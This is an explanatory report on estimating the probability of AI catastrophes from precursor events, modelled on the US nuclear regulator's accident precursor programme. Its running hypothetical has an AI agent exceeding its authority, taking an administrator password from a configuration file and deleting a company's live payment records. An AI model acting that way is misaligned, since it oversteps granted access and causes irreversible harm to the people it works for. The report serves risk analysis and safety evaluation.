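# Estimating the probability of AI catastrophes from precursor events

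## Why the probability of an AI catastrophe is estimated from other events

An AI catastrophe is an event in which an artificial intelligence system contributes to harm on a very large scale, such as dozens of deaths or a billion dollars of damage. Regulators and AI developers want to know how probable such an event is, since this helps decide whether a developer should release a system and how many safeguards it needs. Because they have no usable record of past catastrophes, they count smaller, more frequent events, such as an AI program using a password that nobody gave it, and use these to estimate the probability of a catastrophe. Nuclear engineers have used a similar method since the 1970s. The accuracy of the estimate depends on the assumptions that connect the smaller events to the catastrophe.

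### Where the line lies

California's Senate Bill 53, which became law in September 2025, covers developers of frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the law in the AGORA database, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user. Because the harm must come from a single incident, a thousand small frauds that total more than a billion dollars would probably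 fall outside the definition.

Illinois has adopted a virtually identical definition, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), and its law takes effect on January 1, 2027, the same day as New York's. The threshold of 50 people is a legislative choice and has already changed. New York's original law set it at 100 or more people, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), and an earlier draft of the California bill set it at more than 100, according to a committee analysis from the California State Assembly. Other thresholds are much higher. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy for dangerous capabilities, reserves the term "severe harm" for events that kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or that cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars, and *Dimensional Characterization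 and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) gives several million fatalities as an example. A higher threshold means a lower probability, so an estimate for one threshold is of little use for another.

The American state laws define severity with a number but describe probability only as "foreseeable and material". The EU AI Act defines risk as the combination of probability and severity, but Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, find that no official guidance yet explains how to calculate it. They compare the difficulty to a forecast of a 40 percent chance of rain, which doesn't specify what the 40 percent refers to. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an estimate must state the event, the setting in which people use the system, the time span, and the evidence and assumptions behind the figure.

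An AI agent is a program that takes actions on a computer by itself to finish a task. A convenient unit of analysis is the run, which is one execution of one agent on one task. A catastrophe, C, is an event that crosses the 50-person or billion-dollar threshold, and the goal is to estimate P(C), the probability that a run ends in a catastrophe.

### Three obstacles to direct counting

The usual way to estimate a failure rate is to run a system many times and count the failures. This does not work for AI catastrophes, because they cannot be allowed to happen. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* defines catastrophic behaviour as behaviour that "must never occur in the real world". Older hazardous industries faced the same problem. Tamuz (2004), in *Understanding Accident Precursors*, observes that accidents in these industries do too much damage for people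 to learn by trial and error, and that the few that occur teach less than one would hope, because an investigator looking at a single crash often cannot tell its causes from coincidences.

A second obstacle is that a catastrophe takes place in the world, while a test records what a model produces. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) treats a model's capabilities as sources of risk rather than risks in themselves, because harm also depends on how attackers behave and how vulnerable real targets are. A delete command that is harmless on a test machine can be ruinous on a bank's live system. Instead of observing harm directly, a tester could use a detector, a program that judges whether a proposed action would cause a disaster. The Alignment Research Center assumes such a detector in its analysis, but acknowledges in an appendix that it does not know how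 to build one with the properties it needs.

Even if testers had a perfect detector and could run everything in a safe simulation, catastrophic behaviour could be too rare for them to observe. The Alignment Research Center points out that if such behaviour is improbable enough, even billions of samples might contain no instance of it.

### The rule of three

Statisticians have a simple formula for what a record with no failures establishes. Suppose each run has the same unknown probability p of ending in catastrophe, and runs do not influence one another. The chance that N runs all pass without one is (1 − p)^N. To get a 95% upper bound, find the value of p at which so clean a record would turn up only 5% of the time:

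(1 − p)^N = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ 3/N

The 3 in 3/N is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up from 2.996. A higher failure rate p would make N trials without a failure even less likely. *CORE-RL* (2026), which presents a method for certifying automated control policies, gives the general form of the bound, 1 − δ^(1/N), where δ is the tester's accepted chance of error. At a 10% chance of error, about 45 trials without a failure are enough to claim a failure rate below 5%. *ANI-Gamut* (2026) applies the 3/N version to AI agents that operate networks and concludes that claiming a damage rate below 1% takes a few hundred runs per condition.

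Suppose a fleet of agents has completed 10 million runs without a catastrophe. The 95% upper confidence bound on the catastrophe rate is then about 3 in 10 million per run. At that rate, the next 10 million runs would have a 95% chance of containing at least one catastrophe, and the next billion would contain an average of about 300. The 300 is not a forecast, since operators would stop the fleet after the first catastrophe, but it shows how high a rate is still consistent with the record. Lowering the bound to one catastrophe per billion runs would take 3 billion runs without a catastrophe.

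*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), a preprint from a security vendor's research lab, traces the bound to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand and asks how far a clean result should move a reader's beliefs. A clean result on 520 harmful prompts multiplies the odds that the harm rate is 1 in 1,000 rather than 1 in 2,000 by 0.77. If both rates are a hundred times lower, the factor is about 0.997, so the result is almost no evidence. Kaur still finds testing useful for more common harms. At a harm rate of 1 in 100, 299 clean prompts are enough to hold the chance of wrongly certifying a system below 5%. Such tests are therefore informative about common harms but not about the rare events that the frontier laws address.

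The bound also depends on conditions that published evaluations do not always meet. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) compared reports from several developers and found that their counts measure different things. One of Anthropic's counts is the number of tasks, each attempted 30 times, while a Gemini report allows 5 to 30 attempts per task, depending on difficulty. Neither number can be used as N. A reported rate of 0% supports no bound if the report omits the denominator. Even a proper count covers only the conditions of the test. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) derives guarantees of this kind for agents and notes that they rest on assumptions about modelling and about the transfer from test to deployment that audits do not check.

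### An agent with a stolen password

No AI catastrophe has happened, so analysts have no past cases to count and look instead at earlier events that could lead to one. Jackson and colleagues recount that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1975 Reactor Safety Study broke a reactor accident into smaller observable events and gave each a probability. The agency later built a programme that scores such events at working plants. The same approach can be applied to AI.

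A company keeps the payment records of thousands of businesses and uses an AI agent for routine database repairs. In one run, the agent exceeds its authority by opening systems unrelated to its task. It then finds an administrator's password in a configuration file and uses it without permission to issue a command that deletes the live records. A human reviewer has an hour to cancel the deletion before it becomes final, and the company keeps backups. If both safeguards fail, the loss exceeds a billion dollars.

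A **precursor** (A) is an observable event that lies on a path to the catastrophe and usually stops short of it. Using the stolen password is a clear example. A run in which the agent opens a folder outside its task and finds nothing of interest is harder to classify. It is a precursor if passwords tend to turn up in that kind of folder. That judgment depends on the analyst's map of the paths, so two analysts with different maps will get different precursor rates from the same logs.

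A **proxy event** is any measurable event that an analyst uses in place of the catastrophe, whether or not it lies on a path to the catastrophe. Every precursor that an analyst counts is a proxy event, but many proxy events are not precursors. Suppose the company tests its agent in a sealed exercise and the agent steals a password that the testers planted. The agent does the same thing as in the bad run, but the theft is only a proxy because no path leads from the exercise to the live records. If the seal leaks, the theft becomes a precursor. Kaur borrows a condition from medicine, that a proxy supports claims about the outcome that matters only if it predicts that outcome in the population of interest. Jackson and colleagues doubt that benchmark scores, the most common proxies, reliably meet this condition, because a score can mix several capabilities and gives no information about attackers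 or defences.

A **barrier** is anything that can stop a precursor from becoming a catastrophe, such as a permission check, a backup or a human review. An analyst has to judge a barrier against a particular precursor. For example, if the company stores its backups under the account that the stolen password opens, they protect against a failed disk but not against this agent.

A **near miss** is a precursor after which only a few barriers, or luck alone, prevented harm. Tamuz uses "near accident" for events that caused no damage but could have under slightly different circumstances. If a reviewer cancels a deletion two minutes before it becomes final, and the backups later turn out to be unreadable, a manager could report the episode as proof that review works, but it would still be a near miss. Tamuz warns that layers of protection can hide signals of danger in this way. In her aviation example,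 skilled pilots nearly lost control in the turbulent air behind Boeing 757s even though they were following at the prescribed distance. Analysts at the Aviation Safety Reporting System, a confidential scheme to which US pilots report incidents, noticed the pattern, but the finding did not reach the officials who could act on it until after several accidents.

### The identity P(C) = a·c + u

Every run either contains the chosen precursor or does not. The law of total probability therefore splits the catastrophes into two groups that cannot overlap:

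P(C) = P(A and C) + P(not A, and C)

The first term equals P(A) multiplied by P(C | A), the probability of a catastrophe given that the precursor has occurred. Write a for the first factor, c for the second, and u for the whole of the remaining term:

P(C) = a·c + u

The precursor rate a is the probability that a run contains the precursor. The conditional probability c is the chance that such a run ends in catastrophe. The uncovered risk u is the probability that a run ends in catastrophe without the precursor appearing, for instance because the agent corrupts the records slowly while staying within its authority. Multiplying a by c does not require the steps to be independent, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes when it applies the same rule to the step from a catastrophe to human extinction. The identity is true by arithmetic, but putting numbers into it introduces assumptions,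 especially when someone measures a and treats c and u as known.

Suppose the invented fleet's 10 million clean runs came from the payment company's agent, and its logs contain the following. All the numbers are invented.

| Event | Runs, out of 10 million | Share of the runs in the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Agent exceeds its authority | 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 of all runs |
| Agent also obtains the password | 500 | 1 in 20 |
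| Agent also issues the delete command | 10 | 1 in 50 |
| Loss above a billion dollars | 0 | unknown |

If the delete command is the precursor, a is 1 in a million. If the barriers fail together 1 time in 100, c is 0.01 and a·c is 1 in 100 million. Adding an uncovered risk, u, of 2 in a billion makes P(C) 12 in a billion, or an average of 12 catastrophes in the next billion runs. The clean record alone could not rule out an average of 300. If an analyst counted the first row instead, a would be a thousand times larger, c would be roughly a thousand times smaller, and u might be slightly smaller, since an earlier event can lie on more paths.

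The drop from 300 to 12 came from the assumed values of c and u, not from the precursor data. The logs contain ten delete commands and no catastrophe. By the exact formula, ten trials without a catastrophe put an upper bound of about 26% on c, so a·c could be as high as 2.6 in 10 million. That is almost the bound of 3 in 10 million that the company had before it counted any precursors. To justify the drop, the company would need evidence from outside the catastrophe count, such as trials in which engineers restore the backups, or a record of how often reviewers catch a bad command.

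## How the US nuclear regulator scores accident precursors

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) estimates c for nuclear reactors using a mathematical model of each power plant. Its Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program enters faults that occurred at a working plant into that plant's model and calculates how likely they were to end in core damage, in which the nuclear fuel overheats and breaks down. Core damage stands in for the catastrophe C, although radiation would still have to escape from the containment building around the reactor to harm the public.

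### From the Reactor Safety Study to Three Mile Island

The method comes from the Reactor Safety Study of 1975 (WASH-1400). The Risk Assessment Review Group, or Lewis Committee, evaluated the study independently under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and in 1978 told the agency to make more use of data from operating plants. NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) quotes the committee's advice that "potentially significant sequences and precursors, as they appear" should get the same kind of analysis as in the study, with peer review.

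In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania suffered core damage. A special inquiry concluded that both the utilities and the NRC had to evaluate operating experience systematically across the whole industry. The NRC set up the ASP Program in response to the committee and the inquiry. In 1998 the Commission moved the programme to its research office and asked that the work stay independent of licensing.

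Analysts also scored older events, going back to 1969. The accident at Three Mile Island is not on the programme's list of significant precursors, because the core was damaged. The list does include an event at the same reactor in April 1978, when steam relief valves failed to close at the right pressure after a reactor trip (a rapid shutdown) and the reactor cooled too fast. The programme put the chance of core damage at 6 in 1,000. In September 1977, a relief valve at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio opened nine times and then stuck open, an event the programme scored at 1 in 1,000. A valve of the same kind stuck open at Three Mile Island in 1979 and let cooling water escape. The programme began too late to score either event before the 1979 accident.

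### Event trees and fault trees

The plant models use probabilistic risk analysis. The National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) describes this as estimating a complex system's risk of failure by breaking it into components and finding the sequences in which they could fail. Analysts draw these sequences with two kinds of diagram.

An event tree begins with an initiating event, a disturbance such as the loss of power from the grid, and runs forward in time. It splits at each safety system into one branch for success and one for failure, and every path ends in either a safe reactor or core damage. The probability of a path is the product of the probabilities along it, each conditional on the branches before. A fault tree works backward from a single failure, such as "no power from this diesel generator", to the broken parts, maintenance work and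 human errors that could cause it. Analysts use fault trees to estimate the branch probabilities in the event tree.

Take an invented plant that loses power from the grid. It has two emergency diesel generators, A and B, and either can run the cooling pumps. Each fails to deliver power 1 time in 50, whether because it does not start, its breaker sticks or it is out for repair. If both fail, a steam-driven pump can cool the core until the crew restores power, and this last defence fails 1 time in 20. The chance of core damage after a loss of grid power is then

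1/50 × 1/50 × 1/20 = 1/50,000

Multiplying the two diesel figures assumes that the generators fail independently, but a bad batch of fuel could stop both. Modellers try to include such shared causes, but the National Academy of Engineering warns that models may still treat dependent events as independent, and that precursor data can reveal the mistake. In the invented plant, both diesels would fail together in about 1 of every 2,500 demands if their failures were independent. If reports from many such plants showed joint failures ten times as often, the model would be wrong and the calculated risk too low.

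### Scoring an event with an initiating event

Suppose the grid fails at the invented plant and diesel A does not start. Diesel B does start, and the reactor stays cool. The analyst sets the probabilities of the grid failure and of A's failure to 1, because both happened, and leaves the other probabilities at their usual values:

CCDP = 1 × 1 × 1/50 × 1/20 = 1/1,000

This is the **conditional core damage probability** (CCDP), the chance of reactor core damage given the event that occurred. It is fifty times the model's estimate of 1 in 50,000 for a loss of grid power with nothing else known to be wrong. The analyst knows that diesel B worked but does not set its failure probability to zero, because treating observed successes as certain would give every event without core damage a score of zero. The score estimates how often core damage would follow if the same failures recurred and the remaining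 equipment had to respond again.

A CCDP is the term c in P(C) = a·c + u, calculated for one event instead of a class of events. Because it comes from a model, its accuracy depends on whether the model includes the right paths and how well the analyst knows the branch probabilities.

### Scoring a fault with no initiating event

Now suppose that the grid never failed, but a test shows that diesel A could not have started at any time in the previous 90 days. The analyst calculates how much this fault raised the probability of core damage while it lasted. This is the **increase in core damage probability** (ΔCDP), which the programme uses to score faults of this kind, called degraded conditions.

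The plant model also gives a core damage frequency, which is the expected number of core damage accidents per year from all the initiating events in the model. Suppose that this is 2 in 100,000 a year when everything works and 1 in 10,000 a year with diesel A out of action. Then

ΔCDP ≈ (0.0001 − 0.00002) × 90/365 ≈ 0.00002

or about 2 in 100,000. The subtraction removes the risk that the plant would have carried without the fault. A CCDP has no such subtraction, because the initiating event has already happened. If a reactor trips while some of its equipment is degraded, analysts normally calculate both numbers and keep the higher one.

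The ΔCDP is proportional to how long the fault lasted. If the plant had discovered the diesel fault after 9 days instead of 90, the score would have been about 2 in a million. Even a serious fault scores low if it is brief. *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) describes an event at Watts Bar 2 in Tennessee in May 2024. An operator wrongly closed a valve on one train of a cooling system (one of several parallel sets of equipment that can do the same job) while the other train was out for maintenance. The plant had neither train for four minutes, until the operator reopened the valve. To score 1 in a million in that time, the fault would have had to raise the core damage frequency by about 0.13 a year, or about one accident every eight years. Inspectors rated the mistake as having very low safety significance, and the event is not a precursor.

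The calculation assumes that initiating events are no more likely during the fault than at other times. That is reasonable for many equipment faults at a power plant, though a storm can both cut grid power and damage a generator. It is less reasonable for the payment company in the earlier example. If its backups were unreadable for one hour, an attacker or an agent that knew this could act in that hour, and a score proportional to the fault's duration would be far too low.

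### The thresholds

The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* page sets out the thresholds and the colours that inspectors use to grade their findings.

| CCDP or ΔCDP | Programme's term | Colour of an inspection finding |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in a million | Not a precursor | Green |
| 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | Precursor | White |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | Precursor | Yellow |
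| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | Important precursor | Red |
| 1 in 1,000 or more | Significant precursor | Red |

The agency reports significant precursors to Congress. By these thresholds, the diesel failure during the loss of grid power barely qualifies as a significant precursor, and the 90-day diesel outage is an ordinary precursor.

Each plant has its own CCDP for a trip in which it also permanently loses either its feedwater, which supplies the steam generators, or its condenser, which turns used steam back into water. If that CCDP is above 1 in a million, it becomes the plant's threshold for initiating events. Since 1988 this rule has excluded uncomplicated trips, in which the reactor shuts down and no safety equipment fails, because the NRC considers their risk usually low.

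Under this rule, an event at one plant can count as a precursor while an event with a higher score at another plant does not. In March 2024 a transformer at the Waterford plant in Louisiana caught fire, the reactor tripped, and one of the plant's safety-related electrical buses had to run on a diesel generator. According to Hunter, the event scored 6 in a million, below Waterford's threshold of 18 in a million, so it did not count. Four months later South Texas 1 lost grid power and tripped. That event scored 4 in a million and did count. Precursor counts therefore depend partly on each plant's threshold, which makes them a poor basis for comparing plants.

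Moving a threshold changes how P(C) divides into a·c and u, but not the true accident rate. A higher threshold gives a smaller a and a larger average c, and moves any accident that starts with a minor event into u. The National Academy of Engineering warns that a threshold set too high can miss important events, especially ones nobody anticipated, while one set too low can overwhelm analysts with false alarms. It adds that a precise definition of a precursor may be impossible for a technology that is new or lacks quantitative risk analyses. This may apply to AI agents, which are new and lack such analyses.

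### From event report to score

Federal rules require plant operators, whom the NRC calls licensees, to send the agency a licensee event report after certain kinds of events. The Idaho National Laboratory, a contractor, checks these reports against a list of criteria. A report goes forward if it describes:

- a reactor trip with complications
- an event that could start a core damage accident, such as a loss of grid power or a ruptured steam generator tube
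- the failure of a safety system or one of its trains
- anything else that, in the reviewer's experience, could have led to core damage
- an event that the licensee itself scored at 1 in a million or more

About 85% of reports meet none of the criteria and drop out. In 2024, 141 of 165 did, which left 24 potential precursors.

An ASP analyst then examines each remaining report. Often a simple calculation with pessimistic assumptions is enough to show that the risk was below the threshold. The analyst can also drop an event if the equipment was degraded but would still have worked, or if the fault lasted less time than the plant's licence allows for repairs. At Dresden 2 in Illinois, for example, staff found air in a pipe of an emergency cooling system, but a later evaluation found that the system would still have worked. At Calvert Cliffs 1 in Maryland, a failed transformer disabled a diesel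 generator for 9 days, within the 14-day limit. The analyst also ran the model for that event and got a ΔCDP of 1 in 10 million, which was below the threshold too.

For many degraded conditions, the ASP programme uses results from the NRC's inspectors, who score the consequences of a licensee's mistakes in a separate procedure. This saves work but has two drawbacks. Inspectors' results are often recorded as a colour, and White covers a tenfold range of risk. Seven of the ten precursors in 2024 appear only as White findings. Inspectors also score a fault only if they can attribute it to a licensee's mistake, whereas ASP analysts can score any fault. After a diesel generator failed at Sequoyah in Tennessee in 2023, the NRC decided that no such mistake had caused it, so ASP analysts did their own calculation. They estimated the risk at 1 in 100,000 for one reactor and 1 in 200,000 for the other.

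For events that need a detailed analysis, the NRC uses a computer model of the particular plant, called a standardized plant analysis risk (SPAR) model. The analyst changes the model where it does not represent what happened and makes a first estimate that assumes the crew makes no repairs. The analyst then considers whether the crew could have restored the lost function in another way or fixed the broken part in time. If the crew of the invented plant had an even chance of starting diesel A by hand before the core overheated, the score would fall from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000.

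The NRC limits when a licensee can get credit for a recovery action. The equipment and a written procedure must have existed at the time of the event, the operators must have been trained to use the equipment, and earlier analysis must show that there was enough time. The analyst also considers whether the action would have drawn staff away from other repairs. Without these conditions, an analyst who knows that the crew succeeded could easily assume that success was likely.

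A second analyst and the branch head review every evaluation of a potential precursor, and division managers review those that score above the threshold. The licensee then has 30 days to comment but need not reply. Before 2024, the NRC asked licensees to review only scores of 1 in 10,000 or more. Licensees have an interest in lower scores, but they know their plants better than the NRC does. The NRC expects them to support any proposed change with documents. The analyst records the main uncertainties and, where possible, tests how much they change the result.

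### Four scored events

In June 1985 Davis-Besse was running at 90% power when it lost its main feedwater. An operator error then cut off emergency feedwater to both steam generators, and a relief valve failed to close at the right pressure. The crew closed a backup valve, restored the emergency feedwater by working directly on the equipment, and used an injection pump to help lower the pressure. The regulator scored the event at 1 in 100.

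The event at Catawba 2 in South Carolina in February 1996 resembles the invented diesel example. A transformer shorted during a storm and the plant lost grid power. Both diesel generators started, but a breaker failed to connect one of them, so that generator's electrical bus had no alternating current until operators closed the breaker 2 hours and 25 minutes later. The regulator scored the event at 2 in 1,000.

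Davis-Besse appears again in February 2002, this time without an initiating event. Its staff had found cracked nozzles and damage to the head of the reactor vessel, the steel lid that helps keep cooling water in. After a leak from the damaged lid, the plant could have needed its high-pressure injection pumps and the sump from which pumps would recirculate water. Debris might have clogged the sump, and the high-pressure pumps might have degraded during recirculation. The analysis scored these faults together at 6 in 1,000. Scoring each fault separately would have left out the risk from their combination.

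The highest score on the programme's list is 4 in 10, for a fire at Browns Ferry 1 in Alabama in March 1975. An engineer checking for air leaks with a candle set fire to electrical cables. The reactor lost all its emergency core cooling systems, and the crew cooled it with pumps meant for other purposes. The fire was a near miss in this report's terms because few barriers were left.

Some scores depend heavily on an analyst's judgment. In 1979 a hurricane cut grid power to St. Lucie 1 in Florida while the reactor was in cold shutdown, and a diesel generator failed to start. Analysts assumed a probability of 0.75 that the same event could have happened with the reactor at power, and calculated a score of 3 in 1,000. A different assumption would have changed the score, and the event provides no way to check the assumption.

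### Counts and trends

The list of significant precursors has more than 50 entries, but only four are from after 1990, and the most recent is Davis-Besse in 2002. The rate of all precursors also fell significantly between 1969 and 2023. The NRC attributes the decline to its own initiatives and those of the industry, and says precursor data should be only one input to a judgment about safety. The method changed over the same period. Until 1992 analysts used simplified calculations, which may have exaggerated some risks. In the 1970s and 1980s, however, the screening usually excluded failures that left a backup working. Some of these would count as precursors today, so the NRC thinks the early counts are probably too low.

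Hunter lists ten precursors for 2024. Nine came from 8 of the 24 event reports that passed screening. The programme counts precursors by reactor, and one faulty diesel generator at Susquehanna in Pennsylvania affected two reactors, so that report counted twice. The tenth precursor, a diesel failure at Waterford, had no event report and was included because of an inspection finding.

The ten years from 2015 to 2024 had 74 precursors, the lowest ten-year total in the programme's history. Hunter finds no significant trend in the overall rate (p = 0.6) and a decrease for boiling-water reactors (p = 0.05), and concludes that the industry's risk management is keeping risk flat or lowering it. The data are consistent with that, but at about seven precursors a year, chance alone would typically move the annual count by two or three, so a moderate rise could easily go undetected. Analysts also began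 to include earthquakes in the scores of degraded conditions in 2018 and high winds in 2020, so the same fault could score higher in 2024 than in 2015. There might therefore have been a small improvement even if the count stayed flat.

Diesel generators are a possible exception. Their failures produced 16 precursors from 2022 to 2024, tying the highest three-year total on record, but the trend over the decade is not statistically significant (p = 0.2). At least two of the 16 are second entries for a fault already counted, one at Susquehanna and one at Sequoyah.

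The count also gives little idea of where the risk lies. Two losses of grid power account for about 65% of the total risk from the decade's 74 precursors, and the other 72 for about 35%. On average, each of the two carries as much risk as 67 of the others. A programme that missed one of them would have reported 73 precursors instead of 74, but only about two-thirds of the risk. (The next section takes up how to add scores together.)

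The NRC published its *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2025 Annual Report* (2026) on June 16, 2026. A Federal Register (2026) notice published the same day stated that no event at a commercial nuclear plant in fiscal year 2025 met the criteria for an abnormal occurrence, the category for the most serious events that the NRC reports to Congress. Significant precursors count as abnormal occurrences, so there should have been none that year.

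Future counts may be harder to compare with these. In the ten years to 2024, about half of precursors came from inspection findings. The NRC (2026) announced in March that it had approved a leaner inspection process, which it says preserves strong oversight. If inspectors find fewer faults as a result, the precursor count could fall even if the plants are no safer.

### Known gaps

Two faults that are harmless separately can be dangerous if they overlap. The programme calls overlapping faults "windowed events". Analysts find most of them by reading the plant's other event reports, usually going no further back than the fault they are studying and never more than a year. They do not redo a finished analysis if a later report reveals an overlap, though they check for one when they analyse the later report. Plants often do not have to report the failure of one train in a system with several,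 so the reports may omit one of the overlapping faults. Analysts partly make up for this by reading inspection reports and talking to the agency's regional staff.

The programme also does not evaluate event reports about security. This makes sense for a programme about equipment and operators, but it is a reason for caution in applying the method to AI, because legislators' definitions of AI catastrophe include cyberattacks.

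Most of the plant models do not include fires or floods that start inside the plant. For these, the analyst consults the licensee's risk studies, some of them from the 1990s, and judges whether the missing hazard could push a fault over the threshold. This judgment is usually qualitative, so the published score can be too low by an unknown amount. This gap is serious because the event with the highest score on the programme's list is the fire at Browns Ferry.

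## Turning scored precursors into an accident rate

The simplest way to get an accident rate from scored precursors is to add up the scores and divide by the operating time that produced them. The usual unit of operating time is the reactor-year, which is one reactor running for one year. If a group of plants runs for 100 reactor-years and has three precursors, with scores of 1 in 1,000, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000, the estimate is

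(0.001 + 0.0001 + 0.00001) / 100 ≈ 0.000011

or about 1.1 in 100,000 a year for each reactor. This is the term a·c in P(C) = a·c + u, with the reactor-year in place of the run. The precursor rate a is 3 in 100, and the average score c is 0.00037.

The estimate is right on average if the analysts found every precursor, scored each one correctly and did not count any path to core damage twice. It also requires u to be close to zero, meaning that core damage almost never happens without a precursor that the programme would catch. The estimate is an average across plants, so if all three events happened at one badly run plant, that plant's rate is probably higher than the estimate and the other plants' rates are probably lower.

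Even when these assumptions hold, a few large scores can determine most of the estimate. In the example, the largest score makes up 90% of the sum. If that event had happened just after the period ended, the estimate would have been 1.1 in a million. If precursors arrive at random, the standard error is about 1 in 100,000, almost as large as the estimate.

### Double counting

Suppose a plant loses grid power 0.05 times a year and its backup generators are unavailable 1% of the time. If the two are independent and core damage occurs whenever they coincide, the true accident rate is 0.05 × 0.01, or 5 in 10,000 a year. An analyst who scores both kinds of precursor over 1,000 reactor-years would typically get the following results.

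| Precursor | Number in 1,000 reactor-years | Score of each | Sum of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of grid power | 50 | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| Generator outage of 3.65 days | 1,000 | 0.0005 | 0.5 |
| Total | 1,050 | | 1.0 |

Dividing the total by 1,000 gives 10 in 10,000 a year, twice the true rate. Each score is correct by itself, but the total counts the same accident twice. The accident requires a power loss during a generator outage, and the analyst counts it once by asking whether the generators could have been out during each power loss, and again by asking whether the grid could have failed during each generator outage.

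The overcount grows with the number of failures on the path. If core damage also required the failure of a steam-driven pump, the scores for power losses, generator outages and pump outages would each add up to the full accident rate. So would the scores for each of the three possible pairs of overlapping failures, making the total about six times the true rate. Because the overcount differs from path to path, dividing the sum by a fixed number does not correct it.

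The payment company from the earlier example could make the same mistake. Its logs contain ten delete commands, which give an expected 0.1 catastrophes if the barriers fail together 1 time in 100. The 500 runs in which the agent obtained the password also give 0.1, because 1 in 50 of them leads to a delete command. The 10,000 runs in which the agent exceeded its authority give 0.1 as well. An analyst who added all three rows would count the same risk three times and get 0.3.

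One solution is to score only one event on each path. In the grid example, scoring either the power losses alone or the generator outages alone gives the right rate. An analyst who scores the power losses can still use the record of outages to estimate that the generators are down 1% of the time. A real accident in the record can also cause double counting, if the analyst gives it a score of 1 and adds the scores of the power losses that ended safely.

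The overcount is an old problem in nuclear statistics. *Core damage frequency estimation using accident sequence precursor data*, a Los Alamos paper on US events from 1990 to 1993, examines how much the upward bias of summed scores matters in practice. It compares the sum with three alternative estimators, named after Cooke and Goossens, Bier, and Abramson. Because nobody knows the true accident rate, the comparison can show how far the estimators differ but not which is most accurate. Bier and Yi (1995) avoided this problem in *The performance of precursor-based estimators for rare event frequencies* by testing several precursor-based estimators in a simulation, where the researcher sets the true rate.

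The NRC has a related problem when it scores single events. Its plant models already include the chance that a component is out for maintenance, so NRC guidance warns analysts who enter a particular maintenance outage by hand not to count that chance again.

Summed scores can also be too low. Suppose storms cause half of the grid failures, and the generators are down 5% of the time during storms. The true rate is then 0.025 × 0.01 + 0.025 × 0.05, or 15 in 10,000 a year, which is higher than even the double-counted sum. *Is Core Damage Frequency and Informative Risk Metric?* (2021) argues that the usual calculations underestimate the risk because they cannot account for this kind of dependence between initiating events and the systems that protect against them.

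### The Oak Ridge study and the industry's reply

The first precursor study aimed to use event reports to estimate an overall frequency of severe core damage for US reactors, according to William Cottrell of Oak Ridge National Laboratory (NRC, *RPA Meeting Minutes*, 1983). In *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents* (1982), Minarick and Kukielka screened about 19,400 reports from 1969 to 1979, examined 529 in detail and kept 169 as precursors. They used the precursors to estimate how often initiating events happened and how often safety systems failed, then used these estimates to score the precursors.

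The estimated rate of core damage accidents was 1.7 to 4.5 per 1,000 reactor-years. At that rate, a fleet of 100 reactors would have one every two to six years on average. About half of the estimate came from Three Mile Island. The fire at Browns Ferry and a 1978 event at Rancho Seco in California also contributed large shares. At Rancho Seco, a failed power supply left operators with false readings of the water level in a steam generator.

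According to the study's foreword, some scores might be too high, and the screening might have missed precursors, which would make the rate too low. Other weaknesses could have pushed the rate either way. For example, most of the event trees were generic and might not have fitted a particular plant, and analysts had to judge whether a crew could have repaired a failed system.

In September 1982 the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body, concluded that the rate was thirty times too high, which would put it at roughly 1 in 10,000. *Interim Research Information Letter 136 for the Accident Sequence Precursor Program* (Minogue, 1983), a memo from the NRC's research director, lists the reasons for the difference.

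The industry team counted reactor-years into 1982 but did not add precursors from after the original period. This automatically lowers the rate, and a later Oak Ridge study found more than 50 precursors in 1980 and 1981 alone. The team also assumed that repairs and new procedures after Three Mile Island would work. That assumption is reasonable in a forecast, but it cannot show that the estimated rate for the 1970s was wrong.

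The team's other objections were about the scores. It said that the event trees did not represent the plants' actual equipment, that some of the selected failures were irrelevant, and that the study gave operators too little credit for improvising. These could be valid reasons to lower c. After considering the reviews, Oak Ridge lowered its estimate by about a quarter, to between 1.3 and 3.5 in 1,000, so it evidently did not accept most of the thirtyfold difference.

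Minogue also compared the study with the probabilistic risk analyses that individual plants had published, whose estimates averaged about 3 in 10,000. He found the two "not inconsistent" once he set aside Three Mile Island, Browns Ferry and Rancho Seco and allowed for the uncertainty in both. He justified excluding these events by assuming that the industry had fixed their causes.

Excluding the three events is the weakest part of the comparison. Minogue himself wrote that the risk analyses did not model the operators' mistakes at Three Mile Island well, and that Rancho Seco arguably belonged to a class of accident they had not covered. Precursor data are useful partly because they can reveal such gaps, and removing the events that the models handled badly makes the remaining events agree better with the models. The fixes may have prevented a repeat of those three events, but they would not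 necessarily have prevented the next unexpected one.

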